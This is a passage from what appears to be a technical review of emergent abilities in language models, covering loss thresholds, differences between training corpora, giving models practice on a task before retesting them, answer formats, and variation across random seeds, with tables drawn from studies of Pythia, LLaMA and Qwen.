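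| Training tokens | L∞ | Smallest model that reaches a loss of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.81 | 4.1B |
| 300 billion | 1.52 | 570M |
| 3 trillion | 1.41 | 340M |

With fewer than about 7 billion tokens, no model would reach 2.2, whatever its size. A model with fewer than about 260 million parameters would never reach it, whatever the amount of text. (The example borrows its threshold from one corpus and its constants from another, and it extends the formula beyond the sizes that Qin and colleagues trained, so only the pattern matters.)

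A small error in the loss threshold also has a large effect on the required model size. Lowering the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 raises the required size at 300 billion tokens from 570M to 1.0B parameters.

The definition implies a bend in the curve rather than a sudden leap. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 that the loss falls below 2.2. With 300 billion tokens, the same formula then gives:

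| Parameters | 200M | 400M | 800M | 1.6B | 3.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.44 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Accuracy | 25% | 25% | 31% | 42% | 51% |

Accuracy would stay flat and then rise gradually in a family with all five sizes, but would jump from chance to 51% in one with only the 400M and 3.2B models.

The new definition also changes what "unpredictable" can mean. Du and colleagues say that nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from models with higher loss. But if all sizes share one curve, researchers can train a small model for long enough to predict how a much larger one will score at the same loss. In Du and colleagues' experiment, they could have used the 1.5B model's scores to predict the loss at which the 32B model's scores would start to rise quickly. Only the scores at losses below the small model's final loss would remain unknown. The definition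 is also very broad, since it doesn't require the change to be steep or surprising.

### Losses from different corpora

Du and colleagues acknowledge that a loss value depends on the tokeniser and the training text. Tokenisers are the easier problem. A tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces makes each token harder to predict, so researchers often convert the loss into bits per byte of text:

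bits per byte = loss per token / (average bytes per token × ln 2)

A loss of 2.2 is 0.79 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes, but 1.06 if they average three.

No such conversion exists for the training text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how loss on general text relates to loss on the correct answers of a task. The relationship followed a shifted power law:

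task loss = K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

Here E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses a model trained on the given text can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect on the curve, which agrees with Du and colleagues. Even replacing Llama's transformer architecture with Mamba changed the curve little.

Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared two 417M-parameter Llama models, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, one from FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and the other from C4 (a broader web collection). Both had an average loss of 3.58 across five sets of general text, but on the correct answers to MMLU questions, the first had a loss of 2.24 and the second 5.33. A threshold of 2.2 measured on one corpus is therefore a poor guide to models trained on another.

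For the same reason, loss is a fair way to compare Pythia models trained on the same version of the Pile, but a poor way to compare Pythia with LLaMA, or the original LLaMA models with Llama 3.

The study doesn't test whether accuracy starts rising sharply at a threshold. Task loss followed the power law even where accuracy stayed at chance level, as with Mamba on ARC Challenge.

### Why there might be a threshold

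Even a perfectly reliable threshold would show when an ability appears but not why it appears then. Du and colleagues mention a possible link to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training examples. They suggest, without having tested it, that a model may fully learn some patterns, such as addition, while still far from fitting the text as a whole.

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes a simple model that would produce such thresholds. A language model learns many separate skills, starting with those the training text requires most often, and it learns each one all at once. The loss is roughly the combined frequency of the skills it hasn't yet learned. If skill i has a frequency of 1 / (i × (i + 1)), the loss after the first n skills is 1 / (n + 1). Learning the hundredth skill then lowers the loss from 0.0100 to 0.0099, too small a change to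 see on a plot, but the score on a test of that one skill would rise from zero to full marks.

If all sizes learn the skills in the same order, each skill has a loss threshold that holds for every size. But the model assumes that a skill appears all at once, which is the point in dispute. It also predicts that skills of different frequency have different thresholds. If so, exams and maths share a threshold of 2.2 either by coincidence or because both depend on the same missing skill. Four datasets, covering only two kinds of task in two languages, are too few to tell which.

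### Recall in a toy problem

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, tested the loss threshold in a controlled setting. They generated sequences of points, each point consisting of five numbers. Each sequence had its own fixed rule for computing the next point from the previous one. They cut the sequences into segments, mixed the segments together and put a label before each one to identify its sequence. When a label reappeared, a small transformer had to continue the sequence with that label.

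The task requires two abilities. To predict the first point after the label, the model must use the label to recall the right sequence. For the second point it can ignore the label, because the first point shows which sequence has resumed. Recall from the label appeared abruptly, after more than 10 million training examples, even though the measure was squared error, which gives partial credit. The ability to continue the sequence appeared much earlier.

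Daniels and colleagues trained models of four sizes. The larger ones acquired recall and continuation after fewer examples, but the differences mostly disappeared when they plotted error against pretraining loss (here also a squared error). Recall appeared at a loss of about 0.065 and continuation at slightly more than 0.1. In one version of the test, the smallest model began to recall at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, a sizeable difference relative to 0.065.

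This is the closest replication of the threshold claim. It supports the idea that models of different sizes acquire an ability at about the same loss, and it shows that two abilities can have clearly different thresholds. Its main limitation is that all the models were tiny and learned from the same artificial data. The model used for most of the experiments had 2.4 million parameters.

### When equal loss doesn't mean equal ability

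Qin and colleagues found that loss also predicted average accuracy on five ordinary benchmarks when some models had trained on repeated or paraphrased text. Their models were too small to score much above chance on GSM8K, so the team could not look for a sharp rise in accuracy there.

Other experiments found that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in ability, mostly after changes to the architecture. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, of which only a few process each token. They trained each model on 125 billion tokens and varied the number of experts from 8 to 256. Models with more experts had lower pretraining loss, and results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as the loss fell. On GSM8K, results improved up to a point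 and then got worse as the loss kept falling. Among models with the same loss, those that used more parameters per token did better at maths. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at test time removed this gap.

For such models, a maths score plotted against loss could therefore rise or fall because of the design alone. Du and colleagues limited their claim to a fixed architecture, and *GLM-4.5* (2025) illustrates why. It reports that using 2.5 times as many attention heads did not improve training loss but consistently raised scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, though it gives no figures for the improvement. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes a similar pattern in transformers that run the same layers several times. At equal loss, these models scored higher than ordinary transformers on maths word problems and on questions with a supporting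 text, while scores on tests of memorised facts closely followed loss.

Training settings can matter too. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, some models with similar pretraining loss performed differently, and some with lower loss did worse than others with higher loss. This is weaker evidence against Du and colleagues' claim because they tested their models without fine-tuning.

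Loss can even get worse while accuracy improves. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) includes ordinary language models trained on the same text so many times that their loss on new text began to rise. Their multiple-choice scores kept improving because the gap between right and wrong options continued to widen. Anyone who uses loss as the axis should therefore check that it was still falling on text the model had not seen.

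Pythia avoids most of these problems because its models share a basic architecture and were trained on the same text with little repetition. To test whether loss accounts for the jump in copying accuracy from 52% at 160M to 99% at 410M, one could take the 410M checkpoint whose loss on the Pile equals the final loss of the 160M model and give it the same copying prompts. A score near 52% would mean that the difference in loss accounts for the jump, while a score already near 99% would mean that the larger model has an advantage that loss doesn't capture. Testing several neighbouring checkpoints would be safer than testing one, because copying can improve very quickly during training.

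The 12B model began to copy by step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, whereas the 70M model scored only 5% after 300 billion. If the 12B model's loss at that step was still higher than the 70M model's final loss, no single loss threshold for copying applies to every model size.

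## Giving every model the same practice on the task

Models with the same pretraining loss may have been trained on different amounts of text in a test's format. If one was trained on thousands of exam questions with lettered answers and another on almost none, the first will score higher even if it has learned no more about the subject. A jump in accuracy may therefore mark the size at which models learn to answer in the required form, rather than the size at which they learn the subject. To check for this, researchers give every model the same practice on the task and then test them all again.

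An invented four-option exam shows how the confusion arises. A model knows a share k of the answers and manages to use the lettered format on a share f of the questions. It guesses on all the rest, so

accuracy = 25% + 75% × k × f

| | Smallest model | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers known (k) | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Format handled (f) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
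| Accuracy | 25% | 25% | 28% | 55% | 70% |
| Accuracy if practice raises f to 100% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 63% | 70% |

Knowledge grows by the same amount from each model to the next, but accuracy jumps by 27 points between the third and fourth. When every model gets the same practice on the task, accuracy rises in a straight line instead.

### Practice and leaked answers

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training. Some developers mix instructions and model answers into the pretraining text. Others, including Meta with Llama 3, choose their pretraining text by checking how trial models do on benchmarks. The Pile, which Pythia was trained on, probably contains little such material.

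Leakage means that the test questions themselves are in the training text. Memorising leaked answers doesn't help a model with new questions, whereas practice helps with any question of the same kind. Text that provides practice can resemble the test questions only loosely. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), even the web documents ranked most similar to benchmark questions were only moderately similar to them.

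To separate the two explanations, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in the cloze format, where the model never sees the options, newer models did about as well as older ones with the same training compute. When the researchers listed the options with letters, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. This gap shrank to about one point after all the models had practised on other multiple-choice questions. Leaked copies that included the letters might also have produced a gap, but practice on other questions would not have shrunk it if it came from memorised answers.

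### Fifty-six models before and after practice

The main experiment covers 56 base models, meaning models without later training to follow instructions. They include the eight Pythia sizes from 70M to 12B, the four original LLaMA models, Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3 8B. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested them on MMLU and GSM8K, with five solved examples in the prompt, and then fine-tuned every model on the same data:

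- For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests.
- For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 examples from two collections of maths problems.

Each model went through the data three times. To describe the scores, the researchers fitted

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which accuracy leaves chance, and α is the slope beyond it. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. Before practice, the lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterwards the two groups differed by only about half a point on either test, too little to distinguish from zero.

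The team also created such a lead on purpose. After one round of fine-tuning, the older models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than unmodified copies of the same models. The lead vanished when both groups received the full practice.

The analysis of the jumps used only the older models, tested at several stages of fine-tuning. The last column in the table gives the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a straight-line fit against log compute. The Pythia sizes are approximate matches, calculated from total parameters.

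| Test | Practice examples | Compute at which accuracy leaves chance | Matching Pythia size | Straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 6.9B | 63% |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 2.8B | 80% |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 410M to 1B | 91% |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 160M to 410M | 95% |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | 12B | 52% |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 2.8B to 6.9B | 67% |
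| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 1.4B to 2.8B | 78% |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 410M to 1B | 86% |

Practice lowered the threshold 23-fold on MMLU and 17-fold on GSM8K. Every older model trained with fewer than 10²² operations is a Pythia model, so the evidence for the lower thresholds comes from six Pythia models with 70M to 2.8B parameters.

Without practice, accuracy jumps from the Pythia models, which stay at chance on both tests, to the LLaMA models. After practice, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 (a Chinese family with instruction data in its pretraining text) follow similar trends, so much of that jump came from what the families had trained on.

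### Does practice remove jumps that survive a change of metric?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo recommended the Brier score as a way to make jumps disappear. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the MMLU jump remained under the Brier score but disappeared in the cloze format, even with accuracy as the metric. On ARC and HellaSwag, the lettered format also produced a jump at 10²² to 10²³ operations under either metric, while the cloze format produced none. For the same questions and models, the format mattered more than the choice between these two metrics.

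This is convincing for exams with lettered answers. It also weakens the case for a loss threshold of 2.2 on those exams, since a threshold that moves with practice may partly reflect how soon models learn the format. The claim is less certain for GSM8K, because the published results use only exact-match accuracy, and a continuous metric might have removed that jump without any practice. The experiments also don't cover Wei's transliteration example, in which the loss itself has a kink.

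It is harder to say whether the jumps are gone or have only moved. In their 2024 preprint, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wrote that emergence "largely" vanishes after practice, while in the published version they describe a gradual disappearance. The fitted formula always contains a threshold, c. Even if accuracy rose in a straight line from the smallest model upwards, c would mark the point where that line, extended to the left, met the chance level. Only two of the older models, Pythia 70M and 160M, are below the final MMLU threshold, which is too few to show whether a flat stretch remains.

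The straight-line fits suggest that, after practice on the task, the performance of small models could be used to predict that of large ones. But the fits include the largest of the older models, so they are not forecasts.

### The same facts in six formats

If format matters this much, a single model should also learn the same fact earlier in some formats than in others. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, which has public checkpoints. The facts were of five kinds, such as capital cities and the instruments that musicians play. The researchers counted a format as mastered at the first checkpoint where the model reliably gave at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

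| Format | What the model has to do | First mastered |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Continue "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 steps |
| Fill in the blank | Supply the missing word in the sentence | 70,000 steps |
| Open question | Answer without any options | 85,000 steps |
| Multiple choice | Pick the right answer from four | 99,000 steps |
| Negative multiple choice | Pick the wrong answer from two | 868,000 steps |
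| Verification | Judge a statement true or false | After the final, long-context stage of pretraining |

Someone who tested only true-or-false statements would conclude that the model learned these capitals at the very end of pretraining, even though it could complete the sentences long before then. The gap between completion and multiple choice is much less impressive, because it spans only two checkpoint intervals of about 14,000 steps each.

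The scoring also favoured the early formats. Elhelo and colleagues rescaled each probability so that chance counted as 0 and certainty as 1, and required an average above 0.6. A model therefore needed an average raw probability above 60% for completion, 70% with four options and 80% with two.

Other results from the same study count against a simple split between knowledge and format. If the model stored each fact in one place, it should be able to give any fact it had already given in one format in every other format it had mastered. This prediction failed in 48% of 1,031 tests. Facts that the model could give by completing a sentence carried over to other formats 62% to 94% of the time, depending on the format. Facts first acquired in either multiple-choice format carried over to completion, blanks, open questions or the other multiple-choice format only 3% to 42% of the time. Elhelo and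 colleagues suggest that picking an answer takes less knowledge than producing one.

The formula at the start of this section is therefore too simple, because k depends on the format. A model that masters multiple choice can't immediately answer every question in that format that it could answer by completing a sentence. Accuracy would therefore rise more gradually than the formula predicts.

### Practice inside the prompt

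Examples in a prompt also give a model practice, although they leave its weights unchanged. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) concludes that in-context learning can explain most emergent abilities. On this view, instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to follow written requests, can do little more than their base models can with examples.

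*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same authors, tested this last idea by comparing base models given examples in the prompt with instruction-tuned versions given none. The models were Llama 2 at 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B, and the tasks included three from BIG-bench that earlier work had labelled emergent. Scores in the two settings were significantly correlated for the 13B model, and the instruction-tuned models solved no task that the base models could not solve with examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning extends existing abilities without adding fundamentally new ones.

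That finding concerns the effect of instruction tuning, and the models compared are all too large to show where a jump begins. In-context learning may also appear at a particular size, in which case using it to explain the jumps would leave its own sudden appearance unexplained. For instance, solved examples greatly improved the largest GPT-3 model's addition but hardly helped the 6.7B model. Pythia's jump in copying is also a jump in the ability to use the prompt. Berti and colleagues note that in-context learning doesn't have to improve abruptly, so each case needs its own measurements.

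Some evidence suggests that other abilities depend on in-context learning. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training models on text in a new language. The models could lose in-context learning almost completely within 2,000 steps, and this loss, rather than a failure to learn the language, kept later abilities from appearing.

But prompt examples are a poor substitute for equal practice, because larger models make better use of them. In the 56-model experiment, accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K still jumped when every prompt included five solved examples. Fine-tuning, which unlike prompting changes the weights, moved both jumps to much smaller model sizes.

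### Fine-tuning may teach the ability

The main objection to this check is that it changes the weights. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. If 64,000 examples taught the small models the subject, their higher scores would not show what they knew before, and the original jump would still be a real difference in what the models had learned from pretraining.

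The objection is fairly weak for MMLU. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, note that the practice questions for MMLU are mostly reading comprehension, which can teach a model to choose a letter but is unlikely to teach much law or medicine. The cloze result is even stronger evidence, because the jump disappeared without any training.

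The objection is serious for GSM8K because the models practised on maths problems, which can teach methods as well as format. They also needed far more practice, since 64,000 examples lowered the threshold only 5-fold, compared with 23-fold on MMLU. We would expect such slow gains if the models were learning maths, but a long written solution may also be a harder format to learn than a single letter.

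Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt offer a partial defence in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They gave 61 models, including all eight Pythia sizes, separate practice for each of 24 benchmarks. Among base models, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) before practice predicted performance after practice. They conclude that practice brings out differences already present in the models. But a better base model may also learn faster from new examples, which would produce the same correlation.

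Wang and Heckel try to avoid teaching altogether. They train each model by reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, then on the test questions without answers, rewarding it when it agrees with the majority of its own attempts. Fine-tuned versions of a 7B maths model outscored the base model by an average of 27 points before this training, but the gap almost vanished afterwards. Versions that had trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead, so the method can preserve a real difference in ability. When Wang and Heckel trained on half the questions and tested on the other half, scores barely differed.

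Their method is least useful on the flat part of a curve. A model that gets 1 sum in 1,000 right will usually have a wrong majority answer, and the training will reward it for repeating the mistake.

Three controls would help show whether practice teaches small models an ability or brings out one they already have. The first is to have the model practise on questions in the same format about unrelated material, with the answer stated in a passage. The second is to have it practise on some subjects and test it on others. The third is to give the same fine-tuning to a network of the same size with random weights. If that network reaches a similar score, the practice data alone can teach the task. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for the distinction between teaching an ability and bringing it out.

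### Running the check

Asking the same questions in another format, such as the cloze format for a multiple-choice test, is a useful check before any fine-tuning and takes very little compute. If the jump disappears, the format is a likely cause.

The practice data should match the test's format closely but share no questions with it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw the effect of a mismatch on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, while most of their practice questions had four. Practice reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. When the researchers cut the test to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and it was no longer statistically significant. A second practice set is a useful safeguard because results can depend on where the examples come from. Wang and Heckel saw accuracy on a maths test vary by more than 16% when they fine-tuned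 one model on 1,000 examples from different sources.

Models of every size should get the same examples, but not necessarily the same learning rate. In the 56-model study, Pythia 70M was the only model that did better with a rate above 2 × 10⁻⁵, and some 7B models got worse until the researchers lowered the rate. A badly chosen rate could make the smallest model appear to lack an ability. Zhang and colleagues trained on up to 50,000 examples for five epochs, tried three learning rates, and used separate validation questions to choose the best checkpoint. Fine-tuning all 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, but each Pythia model up to 6.9B fits on one.

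Testing at several stages, for instance after 0, 6,000, 16,000 and 64,000 examples, makes the result easier to interpret:

- If the jump moves to a much smaller size after a little practice on unrelated material, and the random-weight network stays at chance, the original jump mostly reflected the format.
- If scores have stopped improving with practice and the jump is still at the same size, unfamiliarity with the format is not the cause.
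- If small models keep improving as the examples accumulate, or the random-weight network improves too, the practice is probably teaching the task.

This check is of little use for Pythia's copying task. The prompts consist of random tokens, so the task requires no knowledge that practice could uncover, and fine-tuning on them would be very hard to distinguish from teaching the model to copy.

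## Retraining the same model from different random seeds

Most scaling curves show one training run per model size. Giving every model the same practice on a task evens out differences in what they trained on, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck in the training run. The same model retrained from another seed might pass a test that the first copy failed. A jump between two sizes could therefore come from an unlucky smaller run or a lucky larger one.

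### Gradual odds, sudden jumps

Suppose that every run either fails a task and scores 0% or succeeds and scores 95%, and that larger models succeed more often:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Average score over many runs | 19% | 48% | 76% |

The average rises in a straight line. But someone who trains only one model of each size will see nothing except scores of 0% and 95%:

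- In 32% of cases, the score jumps between the small and medium models and stays high.
- In another 32%, it jumps between the medium and large models.
- In 20%, it falls from 95% to 0% somewhere along the curve.
- In the remaining 16%, all three models fail or all three succeed.

Two laboratories could report different thresholds for the same ability without either having made a mistake.

If P is the share of runs that succeed, then

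average score = P × (average of successful runs) + (1 − P) × (average of failed runs)

Average accuracy across seeds can rise with model size because more runs succeed or because the successful runs score higher. Researchers can't tell which happened from one run per size.

### Two hundred runs of the same addition model

In *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (later retitled *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*), Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in transformers small enough to train hundreds of times. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so they needed a method that works beyond the lengths in training. To make this feasible, the models wrote each answer starting from its last digit, and every digit came with a label marking its position.

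The researchers trained 200 models of each size. In one series they varied the number of layers from 1 to 12, with eight attention heads in each layer. In the other they varied the number of heads from 1 to 12, with six layers.

At the smallest sizes, every run failed on the longer numbers. The runs then split abruptly into two clusters, at 3 layers in the first series and at 2 heads in the second. Some scored very high and the rest very low, with most still failing. As the models grew further, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually. The most common score, which is roughly what a single run is likely to show, stayed low for several sizes and then jumped once successes outnumbered failures.

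Zhao and colleagues interpret the smallest size at which any run succeeds as the minimum capacity for the task. This is a real size threshold, but a curve with one run per size will usually jump at a larger size, where success becomes likely. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model is too small.

The minimum also depends on the model's shape. By the usual estimate of 12 × layers × width², the 2-head model has about 1.2 million parameters and the 3-layer model about 9.4 million, so no single parameter count marks the threshold. The exact minimum depth is slightly uncertain because an appendix lists 2-layer models among the most clearly clustered. The effect of shape is relevant to the Pythia family, whose 1B model has fewer layers than its 410M model.

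A second task was to count from one number to another. The models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. With 250 runs per size, Zhao and colleagues could pick out one seed whose scores rose almost in a straight line with size and another whose scores jumped. Picking the most extreme of 250 curves shows only that both shapes can occur. The same seed number also gives unrelated initial weights at different sizes, so each curve is made of one random draw per size, as in the invented example above.

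Counting also produced the U-shaped curve mentioned earlier. As the models got wider, the share of successful runs fell and then rose, while the average score among successful runs kept improving. In an invented example with three widths, the success rates are 60%, 30% and 70%, successful runs score 80%, 85% and 90% on average, and failed runs score zero. The averages over all runs are then 48%, 26% and 63%. Someone looking only at those averages would conclude that the middle model had got worse at counting, when it learned to count less often but counted slightly better when it did learn.

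Accuracy at the training lengths did not predict accuracy at other lengths. One-layer models counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed at length 60.

### The clusters under a continuous loss

Both tasks used exact match, which gives near misses no credit and so could create a cluster of failures by itself. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score. For every problem they took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, and they averaged these losses over the test:

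error = average over problems of (the largest loss on any token of the answer)

The addition models still formed two clusters at the sizes where their accuracy had. The same was true when the researchers used the lowest probability a model gave to any correct token. The counting results were less clear because the failed runs had a wide range of losses.

The score uses the worst token because errors are rare in long answers and an average over all tokens would hide them. One bad token therefore determines the score for a problem, much as in exact match, and the clusters might be less distinct under the average loss. But the score still distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake, and the runs did not fill the gap between the two clusters.

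The successful and failed runs remain far apart even under a metric that gives partial credit, which counts against the sceptics' view that jumps come from metrics that give none. Some smaller models in these experiments already had the ability and some larger ones lacked it, which also counts against the emergence view that a jump marks the size at which models acquire an ability. Once the task was possible at all, the main thing that changed with size was the chance of success.

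### Relearning MMLU and choosing a rule of grammar

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took two finished models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They continued training the models on mixtures of English news and practice questions for MMLU. They did 20 runs on each mixture, each with different random weights.

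| Model | MMLU share of the training data | Accuracy over the 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5B | 10% | Two clusters, one failing and one at 25% or above |
| 0.5B | More than 20% | Above 25% in every run |
| 1.5B | 10% | Above 25% in every run |

Adding practice questions had much the same effect as adding parameters. Either change took the model from succeeding with only some random seeds to succeeding with all of them. Tests on CommonsenseQA gave similar results.

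A score near zero is well below chance, which means that the model did not answer with a valid option. The clusters therefore separate runs that relearned the answer format from runs that didn't, and are much weaker evidence of how well the runs knew the subjects. A test program that only compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D would probably have given the failed runs about 25%, hiding most of the gap. When the researchers looked at loss instead of accuracy, they found additional clusters among the weaker runs.

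The comparison between the two sizes is also uneven because the 1.5B models went through the training data five times and the 0.5B models only twice. The researchers chose these numbers so that both would finish learning, but some of the failed 0.5B runs might have succeeded with more training.

A grammar task shows more plainly how chance can lead to two outcomes. The model turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. The English rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The training examples include sentences such as "The dog can chase the cats that can't climb", where moving the first auxiliary gives the same question. The two rules differ on "The dog that can't bark can run". The English rule gives "Can the dog that can't bark run?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can't the dog that bark can run?"

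The test contains only sentences of this second type. A model gets nearly everything right if it has learned the English rule and nearly everything wrong if it has learned the other. The researchers could change how strongly the training data favoured the English rule by varying the other sentences the model had to copy. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports that some seeds gave smooth trends on this task and others gave sudden ones. The task was designed so that two rules fit the training questions equally well, which makes two clusters much more likely than on an ordinary benchmark.

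None of these experiments repeats the full training of a language model. The addition and counting models learned a single artificial task, and the 20 Qwen runs at each size all started with the same pretrained lower layers. Retraining from scratch could produce more variation, since every layer would differ, or less, since full pretraining gives the model far more text to learn the format from. The original 0.5B model scored 39.5% on MMLU, so the experiment shows that some runs fail to recover a lost ability, which is not quite the same as failing to acquire it.

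### Ten runs of the smaller Pythia models

Full retraining is practical for the smallest Pythia models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs to the existing one for each of the five sizes from 14M to 410M. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. About 7,000 checkpoints are public, so anyone can test all fifty models.

On ARC Easy, LAMBADA, PIQA and SciQ, where the models did better than guessing, accuracy was generally consistent across the ten runs of each size. On the four harder tests, including ARC Challenge and WinoGrande, models of every size scored about as well as guessing, whatever the seed.

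The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410M, the largest size. Their training loss suddenly spiked and their accuracy dropped sharply. If a family's only 410M model were one of these two, the family could appear to get worse with size. Two failures in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The loss spikes are a warning sign, so it makes sense to check a model's training loss before interpreting an odd score. These runs also had unusual weight statistics well before their scores fell.

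Stable accuracy can hide a lot of variation in individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs chose the same answer, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. On a test with four equally popular options, this means two runs gave different answers to about 37% of the questions. Comparisons of individual questions between two model sizes should therefore show changes on this scale from the seed alone.

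Agreement had been higher early in training, with a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000. The researchers suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong answers then. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found a similar pattern in the probabilities that five of the ten runs gave to the next token. The runs became more alike while they were learning how common each token is, then diverged between steps 256 and 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of rare tokens varied most, so scores on a test whose answers are unusual words may depend more on the seed.

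The losses fell steadily throughout, so two runs can lower their loss equally and still predict different next tokens. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) reports that Pythia runs of the same size reached similar training loss but differed greatly in which tasks they could do. This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' view that models with equal loss get equal scores. But Du and colleagues plotted averages over whole benchmarks, which can be stable even if each run answers different questions correctly.

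The stability that van der Wal and colleagues found doesn't contradict the two-cluster explanation, because none of their tests is known for a jump between these sizes. Baherwani and colleagues tested a task that does have such a jump, using a prompt that required continuing a repeated list of numbers. Some of the smaller Pythia runs never succeeded, whereas all ten runs succeeded at both 160M and 410M.

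That result covers one prompt. On the 1,000 copying prompts of Niu and colleagues, the original 160M model scored 52%, an intermediate score that the simple two-cluster explanation doesn't predict. Testing the other nine 160M models on the same prompts would show whether 52% is typical, and it requires no training.

### Seed variation in larger models

For larger models, the variation between runs depends heavily on what people measure. In *ReScraper* (2026), five runs of a 400M model had an average benchmark score of 15.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Three runs of a 3B model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tasks. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the same three runs differed by 1.6 points. Averaging over many tasks hides some of the variation, because good luck on one task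 offsets bad luck on another.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight runs of a 1.3B model trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the data order was the same and only the initial weights changed. HellaSwag scores and perplexity were fairly stable. Accuracy may have varied partly because the model was trained on much less text than the Pythia models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens.

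Random seeds also affect the results of fine-tuning, including when researchers give models practice before retesting them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item test. Error bars based on sampling error alone can therefore be much too narrow for judging whether one model size is better than another.

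Hardly any evidence from retraining LLaMA models with different seeds is publicly available. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group trained ten models of the Llama 2 7B design on 210 billion tokens each, but did not release the checkpoints. Nobody can therefore check how a jump between two LLaMA sizes would look if Meta had trained each size ten times.

### How many seeds are enough

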